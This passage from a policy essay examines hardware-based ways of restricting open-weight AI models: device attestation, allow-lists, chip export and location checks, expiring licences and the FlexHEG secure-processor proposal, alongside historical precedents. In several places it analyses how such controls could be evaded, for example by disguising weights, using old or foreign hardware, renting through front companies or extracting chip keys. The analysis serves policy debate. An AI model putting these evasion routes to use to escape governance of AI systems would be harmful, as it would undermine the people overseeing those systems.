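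Some online games also check the player's computer. Since 2021 Riot Games has required players of *Valorant* on Windows 11 to have a TPM and secure boot. Activision introduced similar requirements for *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* in 2025. These checks make some kinds of cheating harder, but they haven't ended it, partly because a cheat can run on separate hardware. A player whose computer fails the check can still use it for anything except the game.

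In 2023, Google proposed a similar check for the web, called Web Environment Integrity. It would have let websites request a token with facts about the visitor's browser and device, according to 9to5Google's *Chrome not proceeding with Web Integrity API*. Critics compared it to copy protection for websites. Google abandoned the proposal on 2 November, a few months after it attracted wide attention, and turned to a narrower experiment for web content inside Android apps.

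Google had a prototype of its Web Environment Integrity API, so the idea failed because people objected to it, not because it couldn't be built. Apple had already released a comparable system called Private Access Tokens. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (mjtsai, 2023) quotes a news report that called Apple's version arguably less worrying because fewer people use its browser. Chrome is so widely used that many websites might have started turning away browsers that couldn't supply a token.

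A model running on someone's own computer doesn't depend on a comparable service. A bank could in principle refuse customers whose laptops had run an unapproved model, but those customers could use one computer for banking and another for the model. Employers have more influence, because they own the computers their staff use and can already limit which programs run on them. A company could probably block a particular model on its laptops fairly effectively.

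### Closed devices

Apple has controlled which programs run on the iPhone since it opened the App Store in 2008. The phone runs only programs with a signature that Apple accepts. European law has required Apple to allow other app stores in the EU since 2024, but Apple still reviews and signs their apps.

People regularly broke the restrictions on early iPhones, but this practice, called jailbreaking, has become much harder. The person who recommended an Apple-style check for GPUs observed that nobody had published a jailbreak for a recent iPhone running recent software, despite the fame it would bring. Apple designs both the chip and the operating system and can send fixes to all its recent phones. Most owners also have little reason to jailbreak their phones, since the App Store has nearly everything they need.

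The iPhone is the best evidence that a company can enforce an allow-list on devices it has sold, but the list covers only programs. The phone treats model weights as data, so apps in the App Store already let people download open-weight models and run them offline. Apple could require those apps to accept only approved models. This would probably be the quickest way to restrict models on a very large number of personal devices, though it would affect only models small enough to run on a phone.

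PCs are much less suited to blocking unapproved models. Many owners can turn off secure boot or install Linux, and programmers need to run code that nobody else has seen. Microsoft and the PC manufacturers would have to remove abilities people already use, which is harder than never offering them.

### Targets that are easy to recognise

Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes. Since the 1990s, central banks have printed a pattern of small circles on many notes that these copiers detect. Some image-editing programs have used a separate detection system since the early 2000s. These checks have lasted for decades and make casual counterfeiting less convenient, though they don't stop a professional with a printing press.

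Central banks can easily make banknotes recognizable to photocopiers because they design the notes and can add whatever mark the machines need. A counterfeiter wants to reproduce that mark so the copy looks exactly like the original, whereas someone altering a model can change anything that identifies it as long as it keeps giving good answers. There are also few legitimate reasons to photocopy money, so the check rarely bothers anyone.

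In February 2021, Nvidia tried to make its graphics cards less attractive to cryptocurrency miners, who were buying up cards that gamers wanted. It launched the RTX 3060 with a driver that recognised a clear target, the algorithm for mining Ether, and cut mining speed by about half. The driver didn't limit every kind of cryptocurrency mining, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*.

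Nvidia's head of communications said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining. A month later, Nvidia released a driver that skipped the handshake, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* reported. Nvidia said it had accidentally included code meant for internal use, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*.

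Nvidia couldn't retrieve the copies of that driver, so it changed the cards. Cards shipped from mid-May required a newer driver and would not work with the faulty one, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA announces GeForce RTX 30 LHR series GPUs* reported that Nvidia also extended the limit to three other cards and labelled their boxes "Lite Hash Rate". In May 2022 a mining company released software that restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which ended the contest.

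This is a discouraging precedent, because Nvidia's target was about as easy to recognise as a calculation can be. A miner has to follow the algorithm exactly, or other computers on the network will reject the result. But someone running a language model can change both the weights and the order of the arithmetic. The limit also halved miners' speed, so they had as much to gain from removing it as from doubling their number of limited cards. Once someone had written software that removed the limit, other miners could download it.

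### Gun parts and 3D printers

In 2026 New York and California passed laws requiring 3D printers to refuse to print gun parts. The printer would compare each design with known gun parts and reject close matches. This similarity-based block-list is the closest precedent for a device that recognises altered copies of a banned model.

New York's governor signed its law on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, provides for a library of gun designs that printer manufacturers could use to build their detectors. The library would include scans of guns police have seized. The statute also sets up a working group of experts. If they decide the technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until they decide it is.

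California's law followed on 26 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the requirement depend on whether the standards organisation ASTM International publishes a suitable standard. The state will start checking for one by July 2027. If it finds one then and takes the full two years to write its own rules, printers will need the technology from mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the state can stop checking.

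An earlier version was much stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a June draft that would have made it a crime to disable the check in order to make guns. The draft also called for limits on how often the detector missed gun parts or blocked innocent designs, but did not require perfection. In August, legislators removed the $25,000 civil penalty and the detailed requirements for the detector, according to Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. The final law doesn't include the new crime either.

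Experts disagree about whether software can detect gun parts before they are printed. A company that sells software for comparing shapes told ABC News (*Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, 2026) that the technology was ready. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supported the legislation but predicted that it wouldn't work, because criminals would alter their designs or print them elsewhere. Stevenson (*California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, 2026) argues that many gun parts have the same shapes as ordinary parts. If a printer allows a model of a hand drill, gun designers can make their guns look like drills. Stevenson concludes that ASTM will never publish a standard. The evidence doesn't support that much certainty, but the similarity between gun parts and ordinary parts is a real problem.

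Even a fairly accurate detector could block far more innocent print jobs than gun parts, because gun parts are rare. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly rejects 1% of everything else. In a million jobs, it would block 95 gun parts and 9,999 innocent objects. A detector for banned models would have a similar problem if most people running models that looked like banned ones were doing something harmless.

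### Old computers, foreign chips and ordinary processors

Rules for new devices don't change the ones people already have. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported that Nvidia's mining limit did not apply to cards it had already sold. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) notes that the California law also exempts existing printers. However, the final law restricts paid transfers and has no equivalent of the June draft's exemption for private sales of older printers, although the state could still add one.

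Replacing old computers takes a long time. Suppose that every new computer has a model check from some date onwards and that people replace one sixth of all computers each year, chosen at random. The share without the check after five years would be:

(5/6)^5 ≈ 40%

After ten years, about 16% of computers would still lack the check. People who wanted to run banned models would presumably keep their old machines or buy used ones, so the share would fall more slowly among them. A manufacturer could add the check to existing computers through an update, but owners could decline the update if they were willing to go without other improvements and security fixes.

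Old machines will struggle with the largest new models, but a model doesn't need a GPU. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic more slowly. When it generates text, the main limit is usually how fast it can read the weights from memory:

maximum tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights used for each token

A desktop computer that reads 80 gigabytes a second from memory could generate at most about 6 tokens a second with the 13.5-gigabyte version of Qwen3.8-27B, if the model uses all its weights for each token. That is roughly as fast as most people read. In eight hours, it could generate up to about 170,000 tokens, enough for a long novel.

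Larger models can also run without a GPU. GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, but uses only about 20 gigabytes of that for each token. An older server with 512 gigabytes of memory and a reading speed of 200 gigabytes a second could therefore generate up to 10 tokens a second, though real speeds would be lower. Ordinary processors are also particularly slow at taking in long documents, which would seriously handicap an agent searching a large program for flaws. Limiting GPUs would slow that agent down a lot, but would make much less difference to someone who wanted answers to a few dangerous questions.

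To close this gap, manufacturers would have to put the check in ordinary processors as well, which run every other program on the computer. A commenter on the 2023 post on GPU restrictions suggested capping the memory of cards for enthusiasts and adjusting the cap each year. The post's author doubted this would work, because manufacturers could redesign their products to stay just under the limit without losing performance. More broadly, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten described AI chips as somewhat optimised versions of things that billions of consumers already own.

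Foreign hardware is another way around the check. A country can require the check in computers sold in its shops but not in those sold abroad, and a traveller can bring a laptop home. China's chipmakers would have little reason to enforce an American list of banned models, especially if it included Chinese ones. Someone could also rent a server abroad and upload the weights to it.

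## The dispute over who controls a personal computer

In 2002 people were already arguing about whether a personal computer should enforce someone else's rules on its owner. Those rules concerned music, films and documents, but most of the arguments apply to AI models with little change. Enough time has passed to check some of the predictions made then.

### What the industry planned

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), whose members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM and HP, wrote the specification for the chip later called the TPM. By May 2002 IBM was selling laptops that contained the chip. The alliance became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003.

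Microsoft's own project, Palladium, went further. Schoen (2003) explained its main features in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Programs would have protected memory, as in today's trusted execution environments, and would receive keystrokes by a route that spying software couldn't tap. Microsoft also planned to include sealed storage and remote attestation. Existing Windows programs would still work, and Schoen corrected people who thought the hardware would refuse to run unapproved programs.

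Palladium could have protected an owner's diary from a virus. It could also have let a studio send a film to a computer only if attestation showed that the computer was running a player that wouldn't make copies. In both cases the hardware would keep a secret from everything except one approved program, but with the film it would be keeping the secret from the computer's owner.

### The critics

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman (2002) expected programs to keep downloading new rules and applying them to files people already had. An email ordering an employee to do something illegal might vanish after two weeks or fail to open on a reporter's computer. He later added that supporters were often right about the benefits, but that these were minor and available in other ways. His example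 was GPG, a free encryption program that decrypts a message into ordinary text the user can copy or forward, while a Palladium program could display the text but refuse to copy it.

In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Ross Anderson (2003), a security engineer at Cambridge, describes how censorship might develop. Programs would check every file they opened against a downloaded blacklist. Police would first use the blacklist against an image of child abuse or a manual for sabotaging railways. Next, someone would win a court order against a document in a libel or copyright case. Eventually, a dictator's secret police would delete everything a dissident had written on her computer, including copies held elsewhere.

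Anderson compared two English translations of the Bible. John Wycliffe's appeared in the 1380s, before printing, and the authorities easily suppressed the movement around it. William Tyndale printed over 50,000 copies of his New Testament before they caught him. Anderson warned that trusted computing would make suppression easy again by letting courts "unpublish" a book. A government would need much the same power to withdraw an open-weight model from everyone who had downloaded it.

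An owner could always turn the chip off, but would then lose the keys to any protected files. Anderson imagined a law firm that held protected documents from a thousand clients and would need each client's permission to move them to competing software. He thought that by 2008 owners might find it intolerable to turn trusted computing off.

The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow argued more broadly, in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), that nobody knows how to make a computer that runs every program except those somebody dislikes. He compared computers to wheels. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars and people will still have cars, but it can't order a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. In his view, a company that sells a restricted "appliance" is selling a complete computer with spyware on it. He expected the fight over copyright to look minor beside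 later ones over radios, 3D printers and biology equipment. He admitted that some programs would frighten even him, but predicted that bans on them wouldn't work.

Doctorow argued that controls that don't work are still dangerous, because legislators respond to a failed rule with a stricter one. A failed control can also burden the people who obey it. Early copy protection annoyed customers who had paid for their software and hardly affected those who hadn't.

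### The defenders

In October 2002, David Safford, a researcher at IBM, replied to Anderson and two other critics in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), stressing that the views were his own. He objected that they had confused the TCPA chip with Palladium and with copy protection. The chip only answered requests and couldn't block a program, though Anderson had written that it took charge when the computer started. The specification contained no list of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers. Owners could disable the chip, and in IBM's version they could unplug it. In his 2003 text, Anderson conceded part of this by describing the chip as a passive monitor.

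Safford saw the chip as a way to protect the owner. A private key created inside it never leaves unencrypted, so a virus can't steal it. Sealed storage also keeps the owner's files locked if a virus alters the operating system. IBM hadn't designed the chip to withstand an owner with laboratory equipment, which would be strange if its purpose were copy protection. Safford thought copy protection was "stupid", but he said condemning trusted computing because it could enable copy protection was like banning encryption because terrorists can use it.

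The comparison with encryption works well for sealed storage but less well for attestation. Encryption helps people keep information from strangers, whereas attestation gives strangers information that the owner can't falsify. Safford also pointed out that a company could create a blacklist without the chip, but as Schoen observed, an owner could get around such a list by altering the program or running it inside a simulated computer. Attestation would let the company detect either method.

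In some cases, most people would also want a machine to limit what its owner can do. Anderson credits Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe, with the example that a car's owner shouldn't be able to turn back the odometer before selling it.

A more important case today is privacy on someone else's server. A patient can refuse to send medical questions to an AI service until its server passes attestation. Stallman thought a computer should obey its owner, but that rule is less attractive when the owner is a company holding other people's private information.

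EFF doesn't oppose every use of attestation. Its *WEI?*, which criticized Google's 2023 plan for attestation on the web, accepted that makers of voting machines might use it to check their equipment, and that human rights workers might use it to find out whether a government had tampered with their devices. It opposed banning the technology but wanted to keep it off the web.

### Owner override

In October 2002, people working on trusted computing asked some of their critics how to keep its good uses and prevent the bad ones. Boing Boing published Schoen's first outline of an answer in *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). He called it owner override, and it would let owners make their computers give a false report.

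Under the design Schoen specifies in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, an owner who is physically at the computer could tell the TPM to sign a report containing any register values the owner chose. In the earlier example, replacing the bootloader changed the final register value from 317 to 376. With the override, the owner could have the TPM report 317 anyway, and the signature would be valid.

A virus couldn't use owner override, because the override would require the owner's presence and credentials. Ordinary attestation lets a verifier check whether the software has changed, but with owner override the verifier could check only whether it had changed without the owner's knowledge.

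| Use of attestation | Does it survive owner override? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a virus on a customer's computer | Yes | The virus can't use the override |
| Checking an employer's own computers | Yes | The employer is the owner |
| Stopping cheats in online games | No | The player is the owner |
| Preventing copies of a film | No | The viewer is the owner |
| Trusting calculations done on volunteers' computers | No | The volunteer is the owner |
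| Checking a cloud company's server | No | The cloud company is the owner |
| Releasing locked AI weights to a customer's server | No | The customer is the owner |

Schoen discussed all of these except the last two, which follow from the same reasoning. An owner running a forbidden program would report an approved one. The verifier would get the same signed message from an owner who really was running the approved program, so it couldn't tell the two apart. A check for banned AI models would fail in the same way.

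Schoen accepted that game companies and some scientists would lose out. Losing private cloud computing would be worse, though manufacturers could put the override in personal computers and leave it out of servers.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, liked the override. CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* says it would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. A 2003 post at Stanford CIS compares it with a legal rule against misusing the information in attestation reports. Such a rule might be difficult to enforce, because a company could easily present shutting out competitors as a security measure. The post doesn't choose between the two, but its guess is that lawyers would tend to prefer the rule and technologists the override.

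The companies resisted owner override, and TPMs still don't have it. Some developers argued that owners didn't need it because they could decline to give a report at all. Schoen replied that this choice means little if a bank or website turns away everyone who declines.

### The argument moves to AI

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argues that nobody can guarantee users won't do harm with these models, because they are general-purpose tools, like computers or pens. In his view, the only way to rule out misuse is to give users a narrow service instead of the models themselves. That would give a few companies far more power than everyone else, and anyone who wanted a share of it would have a reason to steal the weights or train a rival model.

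Howard would regulate harmful uses and protect the places where people could do damage. If someone might use a DNA printer to make a pathogen, he would secure the DNA printers. He concedes that this would be a big job but thinks it would be much less invasive than restricting every computer. A secured printer might also have to block its owner's commands, but the owner would lose little because the printer is a specialised machine, more like Doctorow's car than his wheel.

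Howard is right that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is safe, but a partial limit could still stop some people from misusing one. He also argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, but publishing the weights lets anyone use it.

EFF's argument about the web has a similar gap when people apply it to AI. EFF compared Google's plan to a shop that handcuffs every customer to prevent shoplifting, which is the shop's problem. A cyberattack on a hospital is not just a software company's problem, so preventing one is a much better reason to restrict what owners can do with their computers than protecting record sales. But the restriction may still not work, because checks on personal devices are least effective against people determined to avoid them.

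Some people accept hardware limits to prevent a catastrophe, a position taken in the August 2026 proposal for certified models. Others would put nearly all the limits in data centres. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from July 2026, defends the plan's controls on specialised AI chips. It compares them to the rules for Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but hardly affect most people. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search personal computers for existing ones.

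Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. The plan would affect personal devices only if their production were heading for about twice its current level. Governments might then cap production or require consumer chips that can't train AI.

Some of the essay's readers objected to that last idea. One hated the thought of copy-protection-style limits on a home computer. Another doubted that such a chip was possible, because AI and graphics rely on the same kind of arithmetic. A defender of the plan argued in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that laws often draw arbitrary lines, such as the American limit on rodent hairs in apple butter. Another reader replied that nobody pays extra for apple butter with more hairs in it, whereas chipmakers would profit from designing chips just below any legal threshold. That reader predicted that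 regulators would then widen the rule until it covered nearly every computer.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check how people use large numbers of specialised chips to train models, without restricting consumer devices. Howard quotes Shavit's view that policing people's personal computers would be ethically unacceptable, but argues that the rules couldn't work without such policing, because people could train large models on home computers linked over the internet. The evidence so far favours Shavit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used specialised chips. But running a model takes far less computing than training one, so rules for data centres don't affect someone who runs published weights at home.

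### Whether narrow controls spread

Anderson's account of censorship suggests that a device check meant to block the most dangerous models would later block others too. His specific forecasts were wrong. Microsoft never released most of Palladium, and in 2008 people could still turn off a TPM without much trouble. In 2015 Stallman called TPMs a "total failure" at enforcing limits on copying and concluded that the ones in PCs weren't dangerous.

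By 2022 he had changed his mind. Newer TPMs supported remote attestation properly, and Google's checks were stopping some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Google dropped its plan for the web in 2023 after protests, but in June 2026 Doctorow wrote for EFF about a new experiment called reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification. It uses attestation from Android phones and would make it easier for apps and other services to block phones with independent versions of Android. Schoen's prediction that services would use attestation to dictate what software people run has held up fairly well, though it took much longer than he feared, and blocking phones is still some way from deleting documents.

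The clearest example of a block spreading to other content comes from the internet, not personal devices. In 2004 the British internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed to block images of child sexual abuse. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to make BT use it against a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge noted that BT already had the technology and that the cost wasn't excessive. In 2014 the same court ordered internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit luxury goods. Anderson had predicted the first two steps in order.

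Apple used its control of the App Store in 2017 to remove apps for getting around censorship from its Chinese store, and in 2019 to remove an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles because the company that sold the copies didn't have the rights. Amazon apologised after an outcry.

Other controls have stayed narrow. Copiers that recognise banknotes still copy political leaflets, and Nvidia never extended its limit on Ether mining to other calculations. Each of these controls recognises a particular target, whereas BT and Apple had systems that could block almost anything, so adding one more item took very little effort.

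A check for banned AI models would be more like BT's system, because officials would have to keep adding new models and altered copies to the list. They could use the same list to block a model for its political answers. A legislature could require a court order for each addition, but in Britain the courts themselves ordered BT to block more.

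## Controls on AI chips and data centres

Nobody can recall a published model file, but a large model only runs on a machine big enough to hold it. A few companies make the necessary chips, and a data centre full of them is much easier to find than a laptop. The US government and some researchers therefore want to control the machines. How well this can work depends on how big a machine each model needs.

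### The hardware that current models need

Multiplying a model's parameters by the bits per weight and dividing by eight gives the memory it needs, in bytes. For three open-weight models of 2026, the results are:

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest practical machine at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A good laptop |
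| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | A workstation with 512 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | A data-centre server |

In 2025 Apple sold such a workstation, a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, for about $10,000. It could read 819 gigabytes a second from memory. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 uses about 20 gigabytes of weights for each token, so the computer could generate at most about 40 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads.

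Kimi K3's published files total 1,560 gigabytes. Holding them in memory would require at least 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Eight of the newer B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, would also be enough. The hardware for either option costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

These requirements are for running one copy. A company with thousands of customers needs many copies, and so does an attacker who wants hundreds of AI agents searching for software flaws at once. Controls on data-centre chips would therefore affect nearly everyone who uses Kimi K3, but only the heavier users of GLM-5.2 and hardly anyone who runs Qwen3.8-27B.

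### Checking who rents the chips

Most people who want a server rent one, so the cloud company can ask who they are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres worldwide. A supplier needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely in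 a third country.

In practice, a data centre has to trace each large customer's ownership to the company at the top and add up the computing power it provides to all customers from the listed countries, counting linked sites together. If the total is above the threshold, supplying the data centre with chips requires a licence. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

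The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to do 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The same chips could hold 38 copies of Kimi K3 at once. The threshold makes sense as a limit on training, but it is far too high to stop anyone from running an existing model.

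A Chinese company could also evade the checks by renting through a front company or splitting its work between unconnected data centres. The rule would not apply to an attacker from an unlisted country, who could rent eight H100s for about $32 an hour, at $4 a chip. It also does not require anyone to find out which model a customer runs.

### Checking where a chip is

Suppliers also want to know whether a chip has stayed where they sent it. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to Gomes, US prosecutors broke up one network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and similar chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

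One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can't make the chip seem nearer than it is, because that would require speeding up the signal. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away.

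The method is too imprecise to show which side of a border a chip is on, and busy networks can make a correctly located chip appear too far away. Someone who extracted the chip's key could also use it to answer from another machine in Singapore. A smuggler might simply disconnect the chip from the internet. The supplier would notice the missing replies, but the chip would keep running.

Nvidia already uses a version of this. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia has sold millions of GPUs, and Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool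 To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Fleet Intelligence was monitoring more than 100,000 at the time. Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

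The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported the same day that the House's defence bill included the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

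Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Commerce could require signals from the chip or accept periodic inspections instead. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reasonably objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a data centre could move smuggled chips before the inspectors came. The March version also left out chips that stay in the United States. It was meant to detect smuggling, so it would do nothing about an open-weight model running on a chip in a permitted place.

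### Licences that run out

A chip could also be built to need permission to keep working. Its maker would install a licensing body's public key and a counter that the owner can't reset. The owner would apply to the body for a signed licence that named the chip and allowed it a certain amount of computation. The chip would check the signature and count down as it worked. At zero, it would slow down or stop until it received a new licence. Each licence would have its own serial number so that the owner couldn't use it twice.

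Government licence checks on AI chips are still a proposal, but commercial software already uses similar checks. Nvidia's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines slows down if it can't obtain a licence. A government scheme would have to build the check into the hardware, where the owner couldn't remove it.

Nvidia opposes anything that would let someone else turn its chips off. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with this position, since software can report where a chip is without being able to disable it.

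The objection has some force, because anyone who stole the licensing body's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down all licensed chips, including those used by hospitals and banks. Longer licences reduce the risk of a shutdown, but they also let smuggled chips run for longer.

An expiring chip licence would work even against a model whose weights are readable, unlike the encryption schemes for locked models. But the licensing body could not use it to stop one particular model, only a whole machine and everything on it.

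### A secure processor beside every AI chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a more precise mechanism called FlexHEG. They would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the secure processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

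If several countries agreed to limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, the secure processors could count operations during training and pass the running total from chip to chip with the weights. When the total reached the limit, they would require a licence or block the work. Other rules in the proposal would restrict the training data, require safety tests during training, or make the chips encrypt any weights they send out so that only other FlexHEG devices could use them.

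The countries would change the rules by updating the secure processor's software, and each update would need signatures from an agreed number of them. A chip that missed an update, due perhaps every three months, would stop working. If an update needs *k* signatures out of *n*, the number of refusals that can block it is:

*n* − *k* + 1

Five of the seven countries must sign an update, so any three could block it. If the chips had no alternative, those three could shut down every chip in the world by refusing to sign anything for three months.

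Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an owner switch permanently to a basic version of the software that only limits how many chips may work together. Their main aim is to stop governments from imposing ever stricter rules. They also want the whole design to be open source and chips to send no information to anyone without their owner's knowledge. These are good protections against an overbearing regulator, but the basic version would also let the owner of a small cluster escape a later rule against a particular open-weight model.

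In August 2024 the FlexHEG team was building a proof of concept from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It was not meant to be fully secure. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the design could work, but they were uncertain how well it would resist tampering and expected the research to take several years. They wanted the design to withstand tampering by governments, a much higher standard than today's protected processors meet.

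### Why training is easier to police than use

Most of these proposals are designed for training. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in constant communication for weeks or months, in a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. The work also follows a distinctive pattern, in which the chips repeatedly process a batch of data and then combine their changes to the weights.

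Running a finished model takes very little computation compared with training it. Each token requires about two operations per active parameter, or 80 billion for GLM-5.2. A long task of a million tokens therefore takes 8 × 10^16 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of a training run of 10^25. A few chips can complete such a task in an afternoon, between other jobs.

It is also hard to tell which model they are running, for much the same reasons as on a personal computer. A secure processor would at least have access to all the weights as they entered the chip, but the owner could disguise them first.

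Regulators could instead let data-centre chips run only approved models. This would be easier to administer than an allow-list for personal devices, because data centres have professional staff and fewer owners. But each fine-tuned version would still need approval, and researchers would need an exemption, which others would try to use.

Limits on training don't cover the most worrying changes to published models either, because these can take very little computation. Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on ten harmful examples would take about 6 × 10^15 operations, which eight H100s could do in two seconds, not counting the longer time needed to load the model.

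A cap on computation would be no better at stopping a single user. At 40 tokens a second, GLM-5.2 needs 3.2 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of what one H100 can do. It needs several H100s only for their memory. A speed limit low enough to prevent that use would make the chips almost useless for everything else. A looser cap could still prevent someone from running thousands of agents, which may be more important to prevent.

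### Open weights on governed hardware

Gomes thinks governments should put safeguards in the hardware and let people publish weights. Most countries can't train a leading model. Only 39 have public cloud data centres, according to research Gomes cites, and 30 of those have GPUs to rent. The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. For other countries, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign provider.

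Gomes expects that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign hosts and unapproved tools, where nobody can see what they are doing. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would make more of their activity visible. Gomes prefers a third policy, in which anyone may download the weights, but chips log training runs, attest to what they are running and limit the computation available to unattested work. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee this.

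The argument about dependence is strong, but the evidence that restrictions drive people underground supports the conclusion less well. Gomes's main example is chip smuggling, which was a response to hardware controls. If it shows that people evade restrictions, it counts against governed chips at least as much as against restricted weights. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those were public tools, which people mostly reach through a provider's website, so the survey is weak evidence about downloaded models.

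Gomes points out that countries without GPUs can run smaller models on conventional servers, which checks built into AI chips would not cover. That may be acceptable if small models are harmless, but the case for governed hardware then depends on large models staying more dangerous than small ones, and on small ones not matching today's large ones.

### A limit of eight chips

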